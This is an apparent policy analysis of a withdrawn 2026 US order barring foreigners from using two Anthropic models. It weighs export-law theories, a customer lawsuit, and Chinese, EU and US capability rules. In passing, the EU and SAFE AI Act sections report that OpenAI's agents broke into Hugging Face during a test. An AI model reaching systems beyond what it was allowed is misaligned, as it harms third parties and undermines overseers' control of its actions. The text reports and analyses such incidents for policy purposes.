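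Frontier models are also much harder to reproduce than encryption software, which a good programmer could write from a published paper on an ordinary computer. Building a frontier model takes a large team and a huge number of chips. Foreign encryption products in the 1990s could match American ones or, given the export limits, exceed them, while the best Chinese models are several months behind American ones. An American access ban can therefore deny rivals a real capability for a while, which the encryption controls rarely did.

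The Cold War is perhaps closer to the present case. Western countries coordinated their controls on technology exports through a committee called CoCom. According to the American Action Forum, these controls delayed adversaries' progress but did not stop them from acquiring the technology.

### When a delay of months is worth having

Even without an access ban, Chinese companies would lag by four to seven months in cyber ability, because they would still have to train a comparable model. A ban lengthens a rival's delay only if it slows the rival's training, mainly by making distillation harder. During the lag, a ban also keeps the American model from users who could otherwise defeat its safeguards. This benefit is small if the safeguards are strong, and it ends when an equally capable open-weight model appears.

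How much a delay helps depends on how quickly defenders can finish their repairs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open-weight model will have a certain hacking skill in five months. A browser maker that needs three months to find and fix the affected flaws, and another month to get the fixes to nearly all its users, will finish a month before the model arrives. The operator of a water plant that needs two years to replace its control equipment will still be exposed for 19 months afterward.

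Project Glasswing made some use of this time, and Fasano and colleagues describe its discoveries as a head start for defenders. But maintainers have been slow to fix what Glasswing found. A government that justifies a restriction by the time it gives defenders should therefore publish how many repairs that time has allowed.

The time is valuable because an attacker with a good open model can act quickly. In October, researchers at Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A published fix reveals where the flaw is, so maintainers who once had weeks to distribute an update may now have only days. Repairs that reach users before such a model becomes available avoid this risk.

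Cryptography needs a longer delay than most software does. Keeping the new weaknesses secret for a few months would protect much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own switch to post-quantum methods, but many governments and small companies will need years to switch. That delay would help them only if they used it to move their most sensitive data first.

A government could try to renew the delay by restricting each new frontier model until rivals matched it. Defenders who could use the restricted models would then always have a lead of several months. Under the June order's nationality rule, however, a hospital in Toronto would have spent each restriction period using a weaker American model or a Chinese one.

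## Whether US export law covers remote use of a model

The Commerce Department can ban access to a model only if Congress has given it the power. Specialists doubted from the start that Congress had. They told Reuters, in a story the Miami Herald ran, that developers generally do not export AI models but let customers use them remotely, which the export rules do not control. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the June order as stretching laws about transfers of technology to cover "mere usage". The department did not answer Reuters's questions about its authority, so outside lawyers have had to infer its legal argument from the letter.

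### The two powers in the letter

Lutnick relied on a regulation and on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the commerce secretary control emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

The regulation is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules BIS administers under the act. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the section lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item the regulations cover. BIS must first find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

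BIS also keeps a control list, which gives each listed item a number. A Biden-era rule would have created a number for model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in 2025. Lutnick appears not to have used a list number. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (Cyber Security News, 2026) describes the letter in detail, including the web portal where Anthropic had to apply for a licence, but mentions no number. The lack of a number doesn't make the order unlawful, because section 744.22(b) also covers items not on the list.

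### Is a model a controlled item?

The regulations cover commodities, software and technology. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A model's weights probably qualify, but Mayer Brown says Commerce had never before treated a whole AI model as controlled technology. Lutnick did not say what other item the two models were needed to develop, produce or use. The definition contains the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before systems like Claude existed.

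A government lawyer could answer that a model is software. But the regulations exempt published software, and the Harvard Law Review essay describes this exemption as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls. The exemption fits an open-weight model much better than it fits Anthropic's models. Millions of people could use Fable 5, but none received a copy, and only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. The government would still have trouble dismissing the exemption if it also argued that answering a prompt releases the model, because by that reasoning Anthropic had already been releasing Fable 5 to the general public for three days.

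### Three theories of what Anthropic exports

A company needs a licence for a controlled item only if it exports or transfers it. When a customer in Delhi uses Anthropic's model remotely, Anthropic would need a licence only if that use counts as sending the model out of the United States. When a foreign student uses the model in Boston, nothing goes to a user abroad, so the government would have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, particular outputs, or any access to the running model.

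Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic copied them to a server in Frankfurt, it would plainly be sending the item abroad. If it let an Indian engineer at its head office open the files, that would probably be a release. This theory gives the United States authority over where Anthropic hosts a model and which foreign employees handle the files. It cannot justify cutting off ordinary users, because they never receive the weights.

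Just Security makes the fullest case that outputs can be exports. The regulations define technology by its content, so an advanced radar schematic falls under the same controls whether an engineer draws it or a model generates it. The user receives the answer, which settles whether a release took place. The developer would count as the exporter because it decides who can use the model and which filters to apply. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even if the user jailbroke the model.

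However, this theory supports controls on certain answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves. Most of what people do with Fable 5, such as summarising a contract, produces nothing that export law restricts. The government could argue that it had to block everything because Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need this kind of justification, and whether it holds depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

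Some of the answers in Amazon's research may not have needed a licence, because published information is exempt and Anthropic says the flaws the model found were already publicly known. Exploit code is a harder case. Just Security argues that writing an answer for one user does not count as publishing it.

A rule about outputs would also be hard to follow. An expert may need hours to decide whether export law restricts a single piece of technical information. The answer can depend on the recipient's nationality and location, and users can lie about both.

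Only the access theory supports the order as Lutnick wrote it. Under this theory, letting a foreigner use the model is itself an export, whatever the model answers. The best argument for it is that a company selling access may gradually hand over the technology through the model's answers, a process known as distillation. Loveless argues more generally, in the government's favour, that export controls have always reached intangible technology and software. That is true, but it concerns what the government may control and doesn't settle whether remote use is an export.

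BIS's own earlier statements are the main obstacle to the access theory:

- **The cloud opinions.** In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied on these opinions widely, and BIS still had them on its website in late June.
- **The 2016 rule.** BIS wrote that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 customer sees only the model's answers.
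- **Object code.** Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. An engineer can work backwards from object code to the source, with difficulty. The deemed-export rule nevertheless leaves object code out.

BIS can change an advisory opinion, but Mayer Brown says Lutnick appears simply to have assumed that the department already had authority over remote access. Distillation is a reasonable reply to the 2016 rule, since thousands of well-chosen answers reveal something about a model. But the order also covered users such as a lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to check a contract and learns almost nothing about how it works. A rule aimed at bulk questioning would fit the distillation argument much better.

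The Harvard Law Review essay answers the distillation argument by comparing model access to object code. Sharing object code does not count as a release just because someone could laboriously extract information from it, so it is hard to see why access to a model should count as one just because someone could distill it. The comparison is stronger for foreigners inside the United States than for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export of software. However, a remote customer abroad receives no copy of the model in any form.

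The order therefore depends on the theory with the least support in BIS's own rules. Lutnick kept to that theory when he exempted some organisations on 26 June, writing that they no longer needed a licence for exports, "including deemed exports", according to Axios. He used similar wording when he withdrew the order four days later.

### From military intelligence to every foreigner

Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence in particular countries. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it odd that Lutnick cited this section for an order covering foreigners of every nationality. It also notes that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

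The best defence of the order's breadth is the risk of diversion, where an item sold to one customer ends up with another. An intelligence service would not open an account in its own name, so BIS could argue that it had to require licences for customers who might act on its behalf. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis. But the firm says a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, has no precedent under these provisions.

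The diversion argument also has no obvious limit. If the chance of someone passing an item on were enough for the regulation to cover every foreigner, it would hardly need to name any countries. BIS would have a stronger case if it had evidence of the particular customers or countries through which Chinese or Russian services got access to American models.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for that kind of evidence on 18 June. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked for the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

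### A letter instead of a public rule

The emerging-technology power could support a worldwide order more easily because it is not limited to military intelligence in named countries. Its difficulty is procedural, but the text published by GovInfo expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs public rulemaking and court review of agencies. An is-informed letter is therefore a lawful form of order.

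Commerce's earlier letters about chips for China were narrower than the June letter, which covered foreign persons anywhere in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the earlier letters imposed licence requirements for dealings with specific customers, and often came before a broader public rule.

The statute also limits which technologies the secretary may control in this way, because section 4817(b)(1) applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires the president to set up an identification process with the Commerce Department, the Defense Department and others. The process must include a period of public notice and comment. The House members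 asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and, if not, why he thought he could bypass it.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the law required no interagency review for this kind of letter. The government could add that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if officials had to invite comments first. Critics can reply that Congress chose the word "identified" deliberately, and that an interim letter covers the period between identifying a technology and publishing the full rule. The critics' reading follows the statute's wording more closely. Since 2024, federal courts have had to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, which makes the government's position riskier.

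The regulation does not require the identification process, but it concerns particular countries. The statute has no such list of countries but seems to require the process, and citing both does not clearly solve either problem. Both powers also apply only to exports and transfers. If remote use is neither, then neither power supports applying the order to ordinary users, even if Lutnick got everything else right.

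Commerce had a more open way to control the models. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* describes 0Y521, a temporary category that BIS created in 2012 for previously uncontrolled items that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the category to publish the technical thresholds that worry the government, so that every developer would know whether the controls applied to its models. Such a rule would define the controlled item more clearly, but it would not make remote use an export.

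Sanctions law covers services more easily than export law does. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), already cover certain cloud-based services. But IEEPA forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model and its answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

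Congress has been considering the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would settle the question of access by adding "remote access" to the activities that Commerce may regulate alongside exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The definition would apply only if the commerce secretary finds that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition does not depend on which country the user is in, so it appears to cover a foreign student in Boston who uses a server in Virginia.

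Even under the bill, the item would still have to fall under US jurisdiction, so the law would not cover a model that a French company built and ran in Paris merely because the model was dangerous. Commerce would also have to show that an AI model counts as an item, and follow whatever procedure applies to the legal power it uses.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page still listed the House bill there in August, and no record of a later vote was found. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they become law first.

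Mayer Brown reads the bill as a judgment that Commerce needs new authority before it can control remote access, and Rozenshtein draws a similar inference from the House's vote. The bill and the vote are useful evidence of how legislators understood the law, but they do not prove that the legislators were right. Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency already has, and one chamber's vote in 2026 does not determine what a 2018 statute means. The cloud opinions are stronger evidence because BIS set out its own reading of the rules in them.

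### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a small Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, took these questions to court. It builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. The company is American, but its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic is not a party to the case.

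Legion claims that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement during the case. The Export Control Reform Act claim looks the strongest, because it raises the question of whether access is an export. The Administrative Procedure Act claim has to overcome the exemption Congress gave most export-control decisions. The published accounts of the letter do not mention IEEPA, so Legion may have included that claim mainly to stop the government from falling back on the statute.

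The complaint also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. This is close to a free-speech argument, since the Harvard Law Review essay traces both the protection for such materials and the exemption for published software to the First Amendment. The government would probably reply that it was restricting what a tool does, not what anyone expresses. That reply is fairly strong for working exploit code but weak for a written explanation of a flaw, and the order blocked both.

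American courts have not settled how far free speech protects software, a question that also arose over encryption in the 1990s. In their August *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) told the Supreme Court that federal appeals courts disagree about when the First Amendment covers computer code. They represent one side in an unrelated case and want the Court to hear it, but they say the appeals court acknowledged the disagreement. Foreigners abroad generally cannot claim First Amendment rights, so an American customer such as Legion is better placed to make a free speech argument than its Canadian developers are.

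Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which removed the immediate reason for an injunction but did not automatically end the case. Federal courts cannot decide a dispute that is over, but a defendant who voluntarily stops the disputed conduct usually has to show that it will not start again. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Commerce explicitly reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back. That reservation helps Legion, but the government could answer that any new order would respond to new facts, and that a court should wait to see them. By early December there was no public report of a ruling, a dismissal or a settlement, so it is unclear whether the case is still pending.

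### Whether such a power would be wise

The order probably went beyond existing law in covering ordinary customers, but had a stronger legal basis for covering foreign employees who could access the weights. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, called the legal framework "facially plausible". The Harvard Law Review essay, which drew on the letter's text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". If a court agreed with the critics, it would be ruling only on what Congress had authorised. Congress could then pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would make a similar order much easier to defend.

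Even if the bill made the order lawful, the order could still be a bad idea. The bill requires Commerce to keep congressional committees informed about planned remote-access rules, including the risk, the method and the likely economic effect, but the committees could not veto the rules. It does not require officials to publish their evidence, check whether users have a substitute, or set an end date. A lawful order could therefore deny millions of harmless people a capability that is available elsewhere.

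According to the legal analysis in Just Security, Commerce should publish guidance explaining the threat, what a company must do to resolve it, and how likely other models are to have the same weakness. The House members also wanted to know who decides when access can resume and by what criteria. Congress could write these requirements into the bill.

Control of the weights has the most secure legal basis, but a lawful restriction can still be unwise. Commerce could probably bar every foreign engineer at Anthropic from accessing the weights, including engineers the company needed to repair the safeguards. Universities, national laboratories and defence contractors already handle this problem with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, training, access logs and audits. Just Security recommends that AI laboratories use the same plans for their foreign employees, who could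 then keep working on the models under supervision.

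## Rules based on location, nationality, ownership and capability

The June order sorted people by nationality. Most other rules on frontier AI, including some still in draft and one already abandoned, depend on other facts, such as where the chips are, who owns the customer, where the developer sells its model, or what the model can do. Officials can check an address or a company register fairly easily, but neither shows much about danger. A model's abilities show far more but are much harder to measure, so governments have tended to combine a test that is easy to apply with one that better reflects the danger.

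### Chips and weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the US export control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* limited this control to advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, if training such a model took more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to any other country.

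The Diffusion Rule also covered some models that foreigners had trained. Under the US foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad with controlled American technology can itself come under American control. The Diffusion Rule extended this to model weights. An Indian company that trained a large enough closed model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips would generally have needed US permission to copy the weights to a server in Dubai, even if its only link with the United States was buying the chips.

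Location also mattered. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* describes one aim as imposing security conditions in riskier countries where companies store advanced models and build large clusters of chips. This is sensible because weights are easier to steal from a poorly guarded building, whoever the customers are.

The rule left out remote use, American users and open-weight models, and it had an exception for deemed exports. Enforcing it abroad would have been difficult, because a file of weights contains no reliable record of where the model was trained or on how many chips. BIS would have depended on companies' own records, informants, or threatening to refuse the next order of chips.

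Industry and allied governments protested the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, so nobody found out how well it would work. The administration formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that the rescission also removed the list entry for model weights. The United States still controls the chips, but it no longer has a rule that also controls foreign models because they were trained on those chips.

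### The customer's headquarters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the Diffusion Rule and introduced new controls on overseas data centres in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule. It took effect on 19 November and applies to chips anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a lot of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

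The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard chip for training AI in 2023. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company below the limit therefore can't train a frontier model from scratch in a useful amount of time. It could still train an existing model further, or run cheap attacks like those on Zero Energy.

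Several provisions deal with evasion, as Morrison Foerster explains. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule applies even if an operator takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. It also covers American chips inside a foreign-made machine, however small their share of the machine's value. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

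This test is narrower than one based on nationality. A Chinese engineer at a Canadian company can use the chips freely, while the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company can't use them above the limit. But a company can move its headquarters more easily than a person can change citizenship. If the founders of a Beijing start-up move it to Singapore and no Chinese parent remains, it counts as Singaporean, even if the same people do the same work. Purpose also matters little under the test, although BIS exempted commercial systems that recommend products or posts and will judge other licence applications case by case.

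BIS added a location-based control that now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one.

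Enforcement depends mainly on chip sellers and data-centre operators, which must check who owns their customers. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and worse treatment under US export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. Both kinds of pressure work because buyers have few other sources of comparable chips. Both will weaken if Huawei can supply enough chips of its own.

### China's draft list

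China has proposed nearly the reverse of the June order. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published a draft in Announcement No. 48 that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December.

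Under the part in force since 16 October, a company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. It has to name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. The draft list would let officials refuse a transaction, which registration does not.

The ministry's announcement contains no technical thresholds, which are in an annex. Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine *South Reviews*, lists three for large models, and meeting any one of them is enough:

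- at least 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in the Diffusion Rule
- at least 2 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights
- abilities among the ten best in the world

Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports the 2 trillion figure. Whatever a model's size, the draft would restrict its export if it was trained on data that China classes as "important", and ban its export if it was trained on "core" data.

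A foreigner could still use any of these models remotely. The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua, the state news agency, that access through apps, websites or programming interfaces is not an export of the model, as Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a company could get an automatic licence to use its own overseas cloud or to publish a restricted model's weights. The draft exempts technology that is already public.

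These exceptions cover most of the best-known models. Rong puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The open versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek are exempt, which leaves ERNIE 5.0, a closed model that foreigners could not download anyway. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, says DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, have already registered and have since released models openly and licensed them abroad. The account had a reason to reassure foreign customers, but its report is consistent with the ministry's text.

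The draft has a large gap as a defence against hackers, because anyone can download a model once its developer has published it. It makes more sense as a way to keep Chinese companies and their unpublished methods in Chinese hands. The ministry also gives a security reason. The draft would forbid the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, which the ministry fears non-state attackers could use against critical infrastructure, but would only restrict the export of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic draws a similar line between finding flaws and exploiting them. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can do both, so how the rules apply to it will depend largely on whether officials classify it as a general model or by its capabilities.

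### Selling in the European Union

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese threshold. The company must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

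A provider outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it for regulators to deal with. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale or have it withdrawn, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties fall on providers, so the law does not distinguish between a model's users by nationality. Its main weakness is that a developer can avoid it by not selling in Europe, even though the model can still help an attacker break into a hospital in Lyon. The law also excludes military and national security uses, and research and testing before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a law aimed at products may not cover accidents of that kind.

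### American rules on capability

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 comes closer to regulating danger directly. It sets a classified capability threshold and asks developers of models that meet it to let the government examine them before release, but participation is voluntary.

Secrecy has some advantages, since a published list of dangerous tasks could guide attackers and let developers train models to fail only those tasks. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether officials apply the threshold evenly, and foreign developers can't know whether their models meet it. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 suggested that cooperation is also less voluntary than it looks.

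Members of Congress want to write such reviews into law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. None had become law as of 4 December.

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
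- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards, although the regulator could still block a model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

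The SAFE AI Act seems best suited to accidents like the one at Hugging Face, because evaluators inside a company could watch tests that happen long before a release. An approval rule such as MONITOR's applies later and would suit Fable 5 better, since the June dispute was partly about whether anyone had approved the launch. But if the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay had started in June 2026, most of its measures would not begin until December 2027, and models have changed greatly in much less time.

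### Access for approved customers

Project Glasswing selects customers one by one. Anthropic chose the first members, so they had access under a contract rather than a statute, and Anthropic could enforce its decisions by closing an account. The Trump administration soon also had a say in the choice of later members and in the June exemption for Mythos 5.

Vetting is based on who the customer is and what it wants the model for, which is closer to what matters than the criteria used in the other arrangements. It works only while the developer controls the servers and can check each customer. The findings can also be open to dispute. For example, no independent body decided whether the telecommunications company that the White House wanted removed from Glasswing had ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

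### Five cases

The table applies the rules to five cases. "Not covered" means only that the rule itself places no limit on the person or model.

| Rule | French researcher at a US lab | US criminal | Chinese-owned firm in Singapore | Foreign model trained on US chips | Open-weight model already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter (withdrawn) | Lab needs a licence | Not covered | Developer needs a licence to serve it | Not covered | Not covered |
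| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Probably exempt | Not covered | Licence needed to send it weights, but not for remote use | Covered if closed and above the threshold | Exempt |
| US data-centre rule | Not covered | Not covered | Covered above the computing limit | Chips covered if the developer has a Chinese parent, but not the model | Not covered |
| China's draft list | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it receives restricted technology from China | Covered only if the technology comes from China | Exempt |
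| EU AI Act | No limit on users | No limit on users | Covered if it sells a model in the EU | Covered if on sale in the EU | Developer may have duties, but copies remain |
| Vetted access | Admitted if approved | Refused unless he deceives the vetters | Developer decides | Depends on its developer | No effect |
| MONITOR bill | Model needs approval, whoever uses it | Same | Same | Hard to enforce without a US business | No recall of copies |

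The US criminal is the easiest of the five for American police to arrest, but export rules don't apply to him because he exports nothing. Computer-crime law applies once he attacks somebody. To stop him earlier, a government needs either a rule about the model itself or a developer that checks its customers.

Apart from the June letter, no rule in the table would have stopped the researcher's work because of her nationality. Even the Diffusion Rule, which its opponents thought excessive, had an exception that probably covered her.

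The Singapore firm could rent a few hundred chips, use a Chinese model remotely and sell a small application in Europe without much difficulty. If it wanted to train a frontier model, however, it would face American limits on the chips, possibly Chinese limits on the technology it could bring from home, and obligations under European law once it began to sell there.

In practice, a government cannot enforce its rules on a copy of a model that someone has downloaded to a private computer in another country. The government can still punish harmful use of the model, forbid its own agencies to run it, or order cloud companies not to host it, but none of these measures affects that copy.

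### A rule needs somebody to obey it

A rule based on capability still depends on location, nationality or ownership for its enforcement. A model that can break into a hardened network is dangerous whoever built it and wherever it runs. But for the rule to have any effect, an evaluator must get access to the model, an official must address an order to somebody who can switch it off, and that person must have something to lose by refusing.

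An American regulator can do all of this with OpenAI. It may fail at the first step with a closed model in a country that won't cooperate, because the developer can refuse to let evaluators remove the safeguards. By contrast, CAISI could test GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, without asking anyone, but it had no power to make Z.ai withdraw the weights. Officials can use a capability test to identify which models to worry about, but they can act on the result only if a company, employee, customer, chip or market is within their reach.

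American nuclear law is the best historical test of controlling information regardless of its origin. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing or making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and it stays secret until officials declassify it.

In 1979 the government used the law against *The Progressive*, an American magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written the article from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but while the case was on appeal another newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ever decided whether the law was compatible with free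 speech.

The law has also covered a foreign invention. In the 1990s an Australian company, Silex Systems, developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers. In 2001 the US Department of Energy classified some of the privately generated information about the process. By then an American company had invested in the work, and the US and Australian governments had signed an agreement to cooperate on it and protect it. The US government could maintain its claim to control the information because Australia made the same claim and the companies wanted to do business in the United States.

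The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was much less successful at keeping the bomb from other countries. It cut off even Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies, and Britain tested its own in 1952. In 1958 Congress allowed close nuclear cooperation with Britain again. Allies who complain about losing access to Mythos can fairly cite this history, although Britain already had scientists who knew how to build the bomb, whereas few allies today could build a frontier model.

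A physical barrier has also reinforced secrecy in the nuclear case, but not in AI. Someone who knows how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is rare, hard to make and fairly easy to monitor. An attacker with the weights of a good hacking model needs only some rented computers.

### How thresholds go stale

Governments favor compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and it becomes less reliable over time.

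The main reason is that developers learn to do more with less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year (an invented rate). A model that took 10^26 operations to build in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25, or a ninth as many, in January 2027. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model and stay far below the American and Chinese thresholds. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more ordinary models exceed the thresholds, including some with no unusual skill at hacking.

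The Diffusion Rule dealt with part of this problem. It exempted any closed model trained with less computing than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. The effective threshold therefore rose as open models improved, so American companies would not need licences for capabilities anyone could download. The June order had no such test for substitutes. But the exemption could only raise the threshold, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations stayed outside the rule, however dangerous its capabilities.

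Further training is even harder to regulate. According to Perkins Coie, a closed model built on an open one was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. If a company added 5 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26, to make it better at writing exploits, the threshold would be 6.25 × 10^25 (a quarter of the 2.5 × 10^26 total), and the new model would not be controlled. Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains to this later stage of training, which suggests that a rule based on the size of the whole training run can miss the stage that produces the dangerous skill.

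China's draft shows some of the alternatives. A limit on parameters is easy to check but also easy to avoid, since a developer can stop just below it, at 1.9 trillion. A rule covering the world's top ten models doesn't go out of date, but somebody has to choose the ranking. A model can also drop off the list when a rival releases a better one, even though the eleventh-best model may be dangerous too.

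The draft's limits on AI agents are based on performance. Rong reports that it would restrict planning technology that can break a job into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and 90% success on the steps. Another criterion covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together at a set standard. The 60-agent threshold may soon look low, since about 1,200 agents were already communicating during OpenAI's test in July. The ministry promises to take outdated technology off the list as the field develops, according to CCTV's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026). In the EU, the Commission can likewise change its threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

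A better rule would use training compute only to decide which models to test, and would base restrictions on the results. The regulator would need the power to test a smaller model when there was evidence of danger, and would have to repeat the tests after significant further training. This takes more work than measuring compute, and it still requires a cooperative developer or public weights.

### When two states claim the same model

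More than one state can have a reasonable claim to regulate the same model. If a Chinese-owned company trains a model in Singapore on American chips and sells it in Germany, Singapore could base its claim on the location of the servers, China on the company's ownership, the United States on the origin of the chips, and the EU on the sale in its market.

International law doesn't generally rank these grounds for control, but it distinguishes between making a rule about events abroad and enforcing it there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey prosecute a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas. It also held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. The United States can therefore pass a law about a model in Paris, but it can't send agents to shut down the server without France's permission.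 Otherwise, it has to put pressure on the company through something the company values in the United States.
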